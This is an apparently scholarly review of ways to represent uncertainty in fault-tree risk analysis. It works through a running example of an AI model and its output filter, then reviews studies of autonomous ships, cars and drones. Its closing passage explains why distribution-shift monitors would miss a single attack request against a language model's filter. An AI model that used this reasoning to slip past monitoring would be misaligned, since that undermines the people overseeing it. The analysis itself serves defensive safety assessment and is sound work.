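Some Bayesians think that nobody needs fuzzy probabilities. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* calls fuzzy logic and other alternatives to probability "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading" and blames their appeal on people equating probability with frequency. The filter's failure rate is a frequency, but the analyst's uncertainty about that rate is a belief, which an ordinary distribution can describe. Flage, Aven and colleagues explain in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* that she can measure such beliefs by comparing them with drawing a ball from an urn. Her probability that the rate exceeds 0.05 is the share of red balls that would make drawing a red one seem just as likely to her.

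Flage and colleagues reply that the analyst is rarely the person who decides. If she decided alone, her own beliefs would be the right ones to use. A company or regulator that receives her figure also needs to know what it is based on, but a probability of 0.7 looks the same whether it comes from abundant data or a guess.

Another reply is that choosing a distribution assumes knowledge nobody has. Aven and Zio (2010) object in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* that an expert who gives only a range has not claimed that all values in it are equally likely. In the running example, suppose the analyst knows only the outer limits, 0.01 to 0.04 for the model and 0.02 to 0.10 for the filter. If she spreads probability evenly over each range, the average probability that both fail is 0.0015. If she spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average is 0.0011.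 Both choices seem neutral, but the first average is 39% higher.

Walley rejects what he calls the Bayesian "dogma of precision", the assumption that a person always has a single rate at which they would bet either way. A sensible person may have no such rate for drawing a red ball first from an urn of unknown colours. They may accept a bet on red at one price and a bet against it at another, and decline both at prices in between. The two prices give a lower and an upper probability, the simplest kind of imprecise probability. Walley's argument is convincing as an account of what people know, but it doesn't show that the upper and lower values are any easier to choose than a single probability, and Flage and colleagues report that assessors need a lot of practice with them.

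### Grades as upper bounds

Imprecise probability also gives fuzzy numbers a meaning. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, describe how the grades of single values lead to bounds on the probability of any set of values A:

possibility of A = highest grade of any value in A

necessity of A = 1 − possibility of everything outside A

necessity of A ≤ probability of A ≤ possibility of A

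The analyst and her colleague now have a definite disagreement about how likely it is that the model's failure probability is 0.03 or higher. Her grade of 0.5 means that the chance is at most 50%, while her colleague puts the limit at 70%. At even odds, she would bet against a failure probability that high, and her colleague would not.

Alpha-cuts become nested intervals, each with a probability of at least 1 − α of containing the true value. The model's alpha-cut at 0.5, from 0.015 to 0.03, therefore has at least a 50% chance of containing it. Testing that claim requires many components. If only 20 of 100 failure rates measured later fall inside their alpha-cuts at 0.5, the grades were overconfident. If 95 fall inside, the result is still consistent with the claim, because 50% is only a minimum. This means the check can't detect excessive caution.

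This reading also justifies the triangle's straight sides. Dubois and Prade report that a triangle covers every distribution with the same limits and a single peak in the same place. This is because such a distribution never becomes denser away from its peak, so the half of each side nearest the peak holds at least half of that side's probability. An expert can therefore define a triangle by giving a most likely value and two safe limits.

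The guarantee can fail at an AND gate. In the running example, a probability of 0.002 that both components fail has grade 0.59, so the chance of exceeding it should be at most 59%. But suppose the model's failure probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04, and the filter's anywhere from 0.05 to 0.10. Both distributions are consistent with their triangles, but if they are independent, the product has a 61% chance of exceeding 0.002. The 59% bound is certain to hold only if the true values of the two inputs always have the same grade, so that a large error in one estimate comes with an equally large error in the other.

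### Grades as evidence

Singpurwalla and Booker (2004), in *Membership functions and probability measures of fuzzy sets*, connect grades with probability another way: they treat a membership function as expert testimony. *Linking Probability Theory and Fuzzy Sets* (Booker, Bement and colleagues, 2002) applies the method to a part of a car's fuel system. The designer had prior probabilities for the part's reliability, but the supplier had only grades for words such as "excellent". The designer used the grades as likelihoods, which measure how well each value explains the evidence, and applied Bayes' theorem. This gave a 74% probability that the part's reliability was "excellent" and a 17% probability that it was "nominal".

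Cattaneo, in *The Likelihood Interpretation as the Foundation of Fuzzy Set Theory*, develops this reading in full. A value's grade is the probability of the evidence if that value is true, divided by its probability under the best-fitting value. Suppose the model fails completely in 4 of 200 tests, so that 0.02 fits best. Then:

grade of 0.03 = (0.03⁴ × 0.97¹⁹⁶) / (0.02⁴ × 0.98¹⁹⁶) = 0.68

A test result could therefore support the colleague's grade of 0.7 for a failure probability of 0.03. But if the model failed 20 times in 1,000 tests, that grade would drop to 0.14, and 0.7 would be clearly wrong.

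The two readings lead to different calculations. If the evidence about the model and the evidence about the filter are independent, their likelihoods multiply, and 0.002 gets a grade of 0.34 instead of 0.59. *Fuzzy Set Theory ⊂ Probability Theory?* (Maris, 2005) shows that the product rule for fuzzy sets corresponds to independent judgements and the minimum rule to judgements that agree as far as they can. An analyst who doesn't say what her grades mean has therefore given no reason for her choice of rule. Cattaneo complains that most papers that apply fuzzy sets never specify a meaning.

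### Four treatments of the same two inputs

A probability box is more specific than an interval and less specific than a distribution. It consists of two curves, and the analyst claims only that the true cumulative distribution lies between them. The triangles supply these curves. For the model, one curve spreads the probability evenly from 0.01 to 0.02 and the other from 0.02 to 0.04. In the Bayesian treatment here, the analyst gives each input a probability density with the same triangular shape as its fuzzy number. The last column below uses the company's limit of 0.002 for fully harmful answers.

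| Treatment | What it needs for each input | Range for both failing | Chance of exceeding 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | two limits | 0.0002 to 0.004 | no answer |
| Fuzzy numbers | a grade for every value | 0.00023 to 0.0038 | at most 59% |
| Probability boxes | two limiting curves | 0.00028 to 0.0034 | 0 to 61% |
| Bayesian distributions | one full distribution | 0.0006 to 0.0023 | 11% |

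The interval's range covers every value the analyst allows. Each of the other three ranges leaves at most a 5% chance that the true value is below it and at most a 5% chance that it is above. For the fuzzy numbers, this range is the alpha-cut at 0.05, with membership read as an upper bound on probability and the errors in the two estimates assumed to rise and fall together. The last two rows assume that these errors are independent.

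Only the Bayesian treatment gives the company a single number to act on, an average of 0.0013. This is higher than the 0.001 from the most trusted values because both triangles extend further to the right of their peaks than to the left.

Aven and Zio report a similar comparison for a fault tree of a reactor's standby liquid control system. With probability distributions for the failure rates, the average probability of the top event was 0.018, and the 95th percentile was 0.060. With triangular possibility distributions, the most possible value was 0.033, and the alpha-cut at 0.05 ran from 0.0012 to 0.0725. A hybrid calculation, which used probability distributions for some failure rates and possibility distributions for the others, gave only a range of 21% to 61% for the chance that the top event's probability was below 0.01.

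### Why the Bayesian range is narrower

The Bayesian treatment adds two assumptions to the fuzzy one. It fixes the shape of each distribution, and it usually treats the errors in the estimates as independent. Their effects can be separated:

| | Errors go together | Errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape left open** | 0.00023 to 0.0038 | 0.00028 to 0.0034 |
| **Triangular density** | 0.00043 to 0.0030 | 0.0006 to 0.0023 |

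Fixing the shape accounts for most of the narrowing when there are only two inputs, but independence matters more when there are many, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. For an AND gate with ten inputs, each uncertain by 20% either way, the fuzzy range at grade 0.05 runs from 0.12 to 5.7 times the middle value. Triangular densities give 0.23 to 3.6 times the middle value if their errors go together, and about 0.6 to 1.5 times if they are independent.

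Cooke gives a larger example, the yearly nitrogen oxide emissions of about two million Dutch petrol cars without catalytic converters. The 90% range for the total was 74.9 to 75.1 million kilograms if the errors were independent, and 11.4 to 137.1 million if they were fully dependent. In the study's own model, the correlation between two random cars was only 0.04, but the small shared error dominated when many cars were added together, so the correlation between two groups of 10,000 cars was 0.99.

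Estimates for AI components often share errors. If the same experts judge both the model and the filter, and they underestimate how often AI fails in general, both estimates will be too low. The same happens if one AI grader with a blind spot marks both sets of tests. An analyst who uses Bayesian distributions should then treat the errors as correlated, which the method allows but a default calculation leaves out.

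Independent errors are also different from independent failures. The model and the filter may share a weakness to oddly phrased requests, and none of the four treatments accounts for it.

### What new test data would change

Suppose the filter now fails completely on 20 of 100 harmful answers, far more often than anyone expected. For a Bayesian, the most convenient distribution is a beta distribution, which acts like a record of earlier tests:

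new average = (earlier failures + new failures) / (earlier tests + new tests)

A beta distribution with the same average and spread as the filter's triangular density carries as much information as about 195 tests with 11 failures. This partly supports the complaint about claiming too much, since the analyst may have had only a few experts' opinions. After the new tests, the average rises from 0.057 to 31/295 = 0.105. If she had given the experts' opinions only as much weight as 20 tests, it would have risen to 0.18.

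The triangular density itself would have been a bad choice here because it gives no probability to values above 0.10, and no amount of data can change that. A fuzzy triangle read as a likelihood has the same problem. Its grades are multiplied by those of the new data, so a grade of 0 stays at 0.

If the grades of a fuzzy number are read as upper bounds on probability, there is no single accepted rule for updating them on new evidence. Walley illustrates this with the statement "Mary is young", which makes every age up to 15 fully possible and every age from 40 impossible, with grades that fall in between. Suppose someone then learns that Mary is at least 5. Under the rule that follows from coherent betting, every age from 5 up to 40 becomes fully possible, so this trivial fact removes most of the information. Dempster's rule keeps the old grades for those ages, but Walley gives other cases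 in which it leads to a sure loss.

Intervals have no built-in updating rule. The new tests give a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.29, which doesn't overlap the old range of 0.02 to 0.10, so either the old range or the new test is wrong. The analyst has to decide which one to keep.

With a probability box, she can update every distribution inside it and report the new extremes. She needs a smaller set than the full box, which includes a distribution that puts all its probability on exactly 0.05 and so can't be changed by data. She could use all beta distributions with averages from 0.02 to 0.10, each counting as much as 50 tests. After the new data, their averages run from 0.14 to 0.17, so the range has moved up and narrowed. The weight of 50 tests is her choice, and a smaller one would let the data count for more.

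### Scoring the experts

When tests are scarce, experts still have to supply the initial estimates, and analysts can check how good the experts are if those estimates have a definite meaning. In the structured method that Cooke and colleagues developed at Delft, experts are asked about the unknown quantity and also answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

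The method scores experts on calibration and informativeness. Calibration is the match between stated and actual frequencies. Out of 20 seed answers, about two should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges. For such an expert, ten would fall outside less than once in 100,000 times. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can score well by answering "between 0 and 1" to everything. The scores then determine how much weight each expert's distribution gets, in place of points for seniority or agreement with colleagues.

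By 2004, Cooke could draw on more than 10,000 elicitations from 29 panels, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanic eruptions. The weighted combination generally did better than both equal weights and the best single expert. Experts were not uniformly overconfident, and they did best in fields based on physical measurements. Perhaps three objected to being scored. The results are encouraging, but they come from the method's developer. If the weighted combination is tested on the same seed questions used to set its weights, the test favours it. Testing it on questions held back from the weighting would be fairer.

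Seed questions should be easy to find for AI filters, because companies and testers measure many failure rates. An analyst could ask the three experts for the failure rates of ten other filters before asking about this one, preferably using unpublished results so that nobody can answer from memory. The experts would need to give numerical ranges, such as "between 0.01 and 0.03", because an answer of "low" can't be scored. Good seed questions are much harder to find for unprecedented events, such as a catastrophic attack that depends on AI help, and skill at estimating filter failures may not carry over to them.

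### Three tests for expressing ignorance

A method expresses ignorance instead of renaming it if its numbers have a meaning that someone can check, if data can change them, and if its ranges widen when knowledge is poorer. The four treatments do differently on these tests:

| Treatment | Meaning can be checked | Data can change it | Wider with poorer knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy numbers | only after choosing a reading | clearly only as likelihoods | not reliably |
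| Plain intervals | yes | only by replacement | yes |
| Bayesian distributions | yes | yes | partly |
| Probability boxes | yes | yes, after restricting the set | yes |

Fuzzy numbers do worst in the form most fault trees use, where the grades come from experts' words and have no stated meaning. Nothing makes their ranges widen as uncertainty grows, either. As the earlier averaging example showed, three experts who disagree can produce a slightly narrower triangle than three who agree. Grades calculated from test results meet all three criteria, since fewer tests give a wider curve, but an analyst with test results could also use them directly in Bayes' theorem.

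Bayesian distributions have trouble only with the last test. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about ten safeguards and gives each one's failure probability a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. Each then fails with an average probability of 0.5, and if the distributions are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. That equals the figure for the model and filter in the running example, where the analyst had some idea of how often each component fails. A system with enough safeguards can therefore look safe even when the analyst knows nothing about them. The full distribution of the result is very wide, so part of the problem is reporting only the average, but a company that compares one number with a limit would not see that width.

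With no information about the ten safeguards, intervals and probability boxes give a range from 0 to 1, which is correct but useless for a decision. Freeling (1981), in *Alternate Theories of Belief and the Implications for Incoherence*, suggests a modest use for such ranges as formal versions of sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the inputs to see whether the preferred decision changes. Aven and Zio likewise want analysts to keep reporting their best probabilities and to add bounds and an account of the main assumptions. In the running example, the analyst would tell the company that the chance of exceeding 0.002 is 11% by the analyst's own distributions, that it could be as high as 61% if only the limits and peaks are right, and that both figures assume the model and the filter fail independently.

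## What studies of autonomous and machine-learning systems have done

Autonomous ships, drones and cars have too few recorded accidents for ordinary statistical analysis, so engineers have tried fuzzy and multi-state methods on them. The sensors and software that replace the crew or driver often include learned components, whose errors depend on light, weather and other objects in view. The studies differ widely in how much of that dependence they model.

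### An autonomous ship

Li, Wang and Yang (2024), in *Risk assessment of maritime autonomous surface ships collisions using an FTA-FBN model*, estimated how likely an uncrewed ship is to collide with a crewed one. They drew a fault tree with 27 basic events and turned it into a Bayesian network, which can also be used to infer the likely causes of a collision.

Thirty-four people rated the likelihood of the events on a seven-term scale from "very small" to "very large". Eighteen were captains or other mariners, ten researched maritime risk and six worked for shipping companies. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings, reduced each average to a single number by the centre-of-area method, and converted that number to a probability with Onisawa's formula. The network then gave a collision probability of 0.0192. The study's scale lists yearly failure rates, so this presumably means about one collision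 per ship every 52 years.

Three of the 27 events concern abilities that such a ship gets at least partly from trained software: recognising targets (0.0048), judging situations (0.0072) and understanding the surroundings (0.0064). Their probabilities make up about a sixth of the total for all 27 events. The tree treats each ability as either working or failed. Low visibility is a separate event in another branch, so in the tree the ship is as likely to overlook a target in fog as on a clear day.

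The tree has only OR gates, which makes every event a single point of failure. People ashore can take control in an emergency, but the tree includes them only as a source of errors. An AND gate could represent an operator who notices a vessel that the ship has missed. The link between fog and recognition would then matter much more, because fog could hide the vessel from both the ship and the operator.

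Li and colleagues calculated the collision probability with "noisy" OR gates, in which an input causes the output only with some probability. The experts judged these probabilities too. For example, a coding error leads to a "developer error" with probability 0.58. With ordinary OR gates, the same 27 inputs would give a collision probability of 0.105, more than five times the result with noisy gates.

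The formula for converting words to numbers also does not match the study's own scale. The scale defines "medium" as a failure rate of 0.001 per year and "small" as 0.0000025. The formula gives 0.005 for "medium" and 0.00022 for "small", which are 5 times and about 90 times as high.

The experts also disagreed strongly. Between them, they used all seven words on the scale to rate how likely a ship was to fail to give way, and those words cover yearly rates from under one in a million to over one in forty. The calculation reduces their answers to a single value, 0.0025. Averaging the rates on the scale would give about 0.004, and averaging the logarithms of the rates would give about 0.00008.

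Li and colleagues defuzzified every input before the calculation, so their result has no range. The two-run method that Dang and colleagues proved correct would have preserved the range. Using the outer corners of the experts' averages, the probability of misjudging a situation runs from 0.003 to 0.015, and the probability of a collision from roughly 0.008 to 0.04, even if the noisy links are exact. The range for heavy traffic, the most likely basic event, overlaps with the range for overloading, the least likely.

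A shipping company that saw those overlaps might hesitate to base its spending on the ranking. Li and colleagues single out four basic events: physical attacks, poor training of shore operators, neglected maintenance and radar failure. Three of them have below-average probabilities. All four probably rank high because of their positions in the fault tree, since an attack is one step closer to a collision than any other event and the other three each feed two branches.

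To validate the model, Li and colleagues raised some inputs and confirmed that the output rose too. Any tree of OR gates passes this test, whatever its probabilities. They also compared the model with expert opinion and earlier studies and found that it agreed. Such comparisons help spot omissions but can't show whether 0.0192 is right.

Other recent studies of such ships use different methods. *Reliability assessment of autonomous maritime navigation systems under uncertainty* (2025) ranks navigation systems with a fuzzy version of ELECTRE, a method for comparing options on several criteria. *A multi-method approach to navigational risk assessment for maritime autonomous surface ships* (2025) combines Dempster-Shafer theory, which assigns degrees of belief to sets of possibilities, with a rule-based Bayesian network.

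### Driverless cars

*Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai and Kantarci, 2025) also combines a fault tree with a Bayesian network, but uses ordinary probabilities. Its top event is a collision, and the combined rate of all failures may be at most 100 FIT (failures per billion hours). Perception accounts for 46.06 FIT, or one failure in about 22 million hours, mainly through missed and misclassified objects.

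Lee (2025), in *Review of: "Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety"*, points out that the reviewed paper describes its failure rates as "randomly assigned". If the rates are arbitrary, so is the paper's finding that perception contributes most, although an engineer may divide a safety budget in any way that adds up to the total.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, measured a detector instead. They ran a publicly available image detector on street photographs with labels for weather, scene and time of day, and added measurements such as brightness and contrast. An algorithm then sorted 6,127 of the photographs into ten fuzzy contexts, each with a typical example. An image's grade in a context falls with its distance from that example:

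grade = 1 / (1 + distance² / spread²)

An image whose distance equals the context's spread has grade 0.5. The algorithm also learned a rule for each context that predicts whether the detector will miss something. It marked two contexts as unreliable, one covering dark city streets on clear nights and the other covering overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the conditions in which the car may rely on the detector.

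This gives the learned component far more detail than the ship's tree does, and no expert had to supply a word. The safety calculation around it is simple, though. Its top event is a crash into a stopped car:

P(crash) per image = 0.232 × 0.0022 × 1 = 0.00051

The first factor is the detector's miss rate in the eight remaining contexts. The second assumes a stopped car every 500 metres, a speed of 40 km/h and ten images per second. The third counts every miss as a crash.

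That last assumption is very cautious. In the scenario, the tracking software loses a car only after nine misses in a row, and a crash requires five more. As with Pai's sign detector, the true figure depends on whether misses cluster. The probability of 14 misses in a row is about one in a billion if misses are independent, and 0.232 if the detector misses either all 14 images or none.

Salvi and colleagues also used the fuzzy rules as a monitor that warns the car when the detector may be wrong, and tested it on images the algorithm had not seen. The monitor flagged 3.2% of them. About 55% of the flagged images contained a missed object, compared with 41% of all images, so the monitor did somewhat better than chance.

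The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses, which are those that could lead to a crash into a stopped car. These occurred in only about half a percent of the images, roughly a dozen, and flagging 3.2% of images at random would most likely have caught none either. This test doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors do. A neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but it also raised a false alarm on 77% of all images, so it did hardly better than flagging at random.

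Herd, Kreutz and Trapp (2025), in *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees*, put fuzzy grades into the tree itself. SOTIF, the "safety of the intended functionality", concerns hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see through heavy rain. Their trees connect such conditions to weaknesses in perception and identify the critical paths. Fraunhofer IKS, the German institute that developed the method, says in *Fuzzy Cause Tree* that engineers can state the conditions in words and run random simulations on the tree.

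Herd and colleagues demonstrate the method on a running example, which can show how it works but not whether its grades predict errors. Engineers can measure rain intensity, so they could replace the grades with ordinary miss rates at each intensity.

### Drones whose state changes in flight

Aslansefat's doctoral thesis, *Addressing Complexity and Intelligence in Systems Dependability Evaluation* (University of Hull, 2023), presents SafeDrones, a method that recalculates a drone's failure probability during flight because a value calculated before take-off can be out of date a minute later. The method combines fault trees with Markov models, which describe a system by its states and the rates at which it moves between them.

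A simplified drone shows why this is useful. Suppose it has six motors, can fly with five, and crashes if it loses two. Each motor fails on average once in 1,000 hours, so its chance of failing in the next half hour is 0.0005:

all six working: P(crash) ≈ 15 × 0.0005² = 0.0000038

one already lost: P(crash) ≈ 5 × 0.0005 = 0.0025

The 15 is the number of possible pairs of motors. The drone can still fly after losing one motor, but a crash becomes more than 600 times as likely, so landing at once may be the right decision. A yes-or-no model that recorded only whether the drone could fly would not show this increase in risk.

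The SafeDrones documentation lists models of this type for drones with four, six and eight motors. It also covers batteries, with inputs such as charge level and wear, and processors, with inputs such as temperature. Aslansefat tested the approach in a fault-free and a faulty scenario. Motors, batteries and processors are all hardware, so a drone in perfect condition could have a low calculated failure probability even when it is about to hit a power line that its camera missed.

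Hull researchers had also worked on fuzzy trees that take the order of failures into account. Kabir, Walker and colleagues applied one to a ship's fuel system in *Fuzzy Temporal Fault Tree Analysis of Dynamic Systems*. Their tree includes a gate that passes on a failure only if its inputs fail in order from left to right. Events in such a tree never end once they have occurred, so it suits lasting failures, such as a burst pipe, better than temporary ones, such as an image detector failing in fog.

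### Setting a learned component's state

SafeML, from the same thesis, deals with the learned part by measuring how much a classifier's inputs in operation differ from its training data. A classifier tends to make more mistakes when the two differ, but the mistakes can't be counted then because the right answers are unknown.

The thesis uses distances between cumulative distributions. The simplest of these, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, works as follows for image brightness:

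distance = largest gap, over all brightness levels t, between the share of training images darker than t and the share of recent images darker than t

If 20% of the training images but 60% of the recent ones are darker than some level, the distance is at least 0.40. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Engineers could use such a distance to set a component's state. They would first test the detector on labelled images at various distances. The following results are invented, and the last column assumes independent misses and the rule of Pai's taxiing system, which overlooks a sign if the detector misses it in at least 7 of 12 images:

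| Distance | State | Miss rate per image | Probability of overlooking the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.15 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.15 to 0.40 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0039 |
| over 0.40 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

While the aircraft taxis, the software would keep updating the distance, and the fault tree would use the matching row. Only state 2 meets the target of 0.0002. In state 1, the system could prompt the pilots to look for signs themselves, and in state 0 it could switch off the alert and notify them that it is off.

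The distance is reliable only when it is calculated from many images. Even if nothing has changed, the distance for a sample of 100 independent images exceeds about 0.13 one time in twenty. With 12 images, it exceeds about 0.38 equally often, which is almost enough to put a healthy detector in state 0. A longer sample reduces these false alarms but delays the response to fog.

Two changes that produce the same distance can also have very different effects on the miss rate, as might happen if fog and a new camera lens changed the brightness equally. The engineers' table therefore holds only for the kinds of change they tested. Aslansefat tried SafeML on artificial patterns, network intrusion records and German traffic signs.

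Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested how well a graded measure carries over to new conditions. They used laser-based car detectors, each made up of several separately trained networks. One of their measures rises when the networks disagree about a car's position and size, and the other rises when the networks are less confident that a car is there. The system rejects a detection if the measure exceeds a threshold. Patel and Jung chose the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, to limit the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, then applied it unchanged in another, such as rain.

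When they counted every frame as independent, they found that some limits no longer held at long range, in rain, or with a different detector and dataset. By the usual score, the measure still separated right from wrong detections as well in rain as before. A limit can fail even when this separation stays the same, if wrong detections become more common. For example, a hypothetical threshold might accept 90% of right detections and 20% of wrong ones. With 900 right and 100 wrong detections, it accepts 810 and 20, so 2.4% of the accepted ones are wrong. With 700 right and 300 wrong, it accepts 630 and 60, and the share rises to 8.7%.

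The thresholds that met the limit in the new condition rejected most of the correct detections, so the planning software received no information about those cars.

Frames from one drive are not independent, so Patel and Jung also counted whole recorded sequences. By that count, neither of their two datasets was large enough to show that any target limit held. Their test has a third verdict for such cases, "not determined", which makes the uncertainty clearer than a fuzzy grade with no stated meaning would.

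### The studies compared

| Study | Top event or error | How it represents the system | Source of the numbers | Result | What it was checked with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ship collision | 27 two-state events, 3 of them learned abilities | words from 34 experts | 0.0192, no range | expert opinion, sensitivity tests |
| Dai and Kantarci | car collision | vehicle subsystems, with several kinds of perception failure | assigned rates | 46.06 of 100 FIT from perception | Bayesian updating |
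| Salvi and colleagues | crash into a stopped car | one learned detector, ten fuzzy contexts | labelled images, assumed traffic | 0.00051 per image | unseen images |
| Herd and colleagues | perception weakness | graded conditions in a tree | fuzzy logic | critical paths | a running example |
| Aslansefat, SafeDrones | drone failure | states of motors, battery and processor | hardware models, live readings | probability updated in flight | fault-free and faulty scenarios |
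| Aslansefat, SafeML | wrong classification | one learned classifier | training and field data | statistical distance | three kinds of benchmark |
| Patel and Jung | wrong detections | one learned detector per dataset, several conditions | recorded drives | verdict on each limit | recordings in other conditions |

The ship study has the most detailed tree but reduces each learned ability to a yes-or-no event. Salvi et al. and Patel and Jung examine a detector closely but build little or no fault tree around it. SafeDrones and SafeML come closest to covering both the fault tree and the learned component. A combined model could use SafeML's distance to set the camera's state, just as a lost motor sets the propulsion's state.

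Only Salvi and colleagues calculated a probability for a top event and then counted such events in new data. They write that the rate of hazardous misses in the unseen images should stay within the calculated bound of 0.00051, but their results imply a rate of about 0.005, ten times higher. The most likely explanation is that the calculation assumed one stopped car every 500 metres, and stopped cars may be much more common in the photographs. Patel and Jung's limits also failed in some new conditions, at least when counted by frame. Both checks used recorded data, which is much better than no evidence but weaker than failures in service.

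These studies show little sign that fuzziness changed a decision. Li and colleagues' recommendations come from single numbers, as they would in an ordinary network. In the driving study, the fuzzy monitor would interrupt the car far less often than the other monitors, which raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of images when looking for hazardous misses. But an engineer could also reduce interruptions by making an ordinary monitor less sensitive. A fair comparison would set all the monitors to flag the same share of images and count the hazards each one caught.

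### From detectors to language models

None of these seven works concerns a large language model. The detector study by Salvi and colleagues comes closest, because it measures a learned component's errors separately in each context. For the AI model and its output filter, the contexts could be the language, topic and style of a request. An algorithm could group past requests, identify which groups the filter handles badly, and give each group a branch in the tree. Reviewers would have to label the harmful answers that got through the filter, which is harder than marking cars in photographs.

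SafeML's approach would transfer less well, because it compares whole samples and an attack may consist of one request. A single odd request among 100 changes the distribution by at most 0.01, far below the chance level of about 0.13. Even a lasting change would take time to detect. In the running example, 5% of harmful requests use odd phrasing. If that share doubled, the distribution would shift by at most 0.05, and it would take about 740 harmful requests to distinguish the shift from chance. By then, about seven fully harmful answers would have reached users. Checking each request for odd phrasing as it arrives would avoid the wait, if the check recognises the phrasing.
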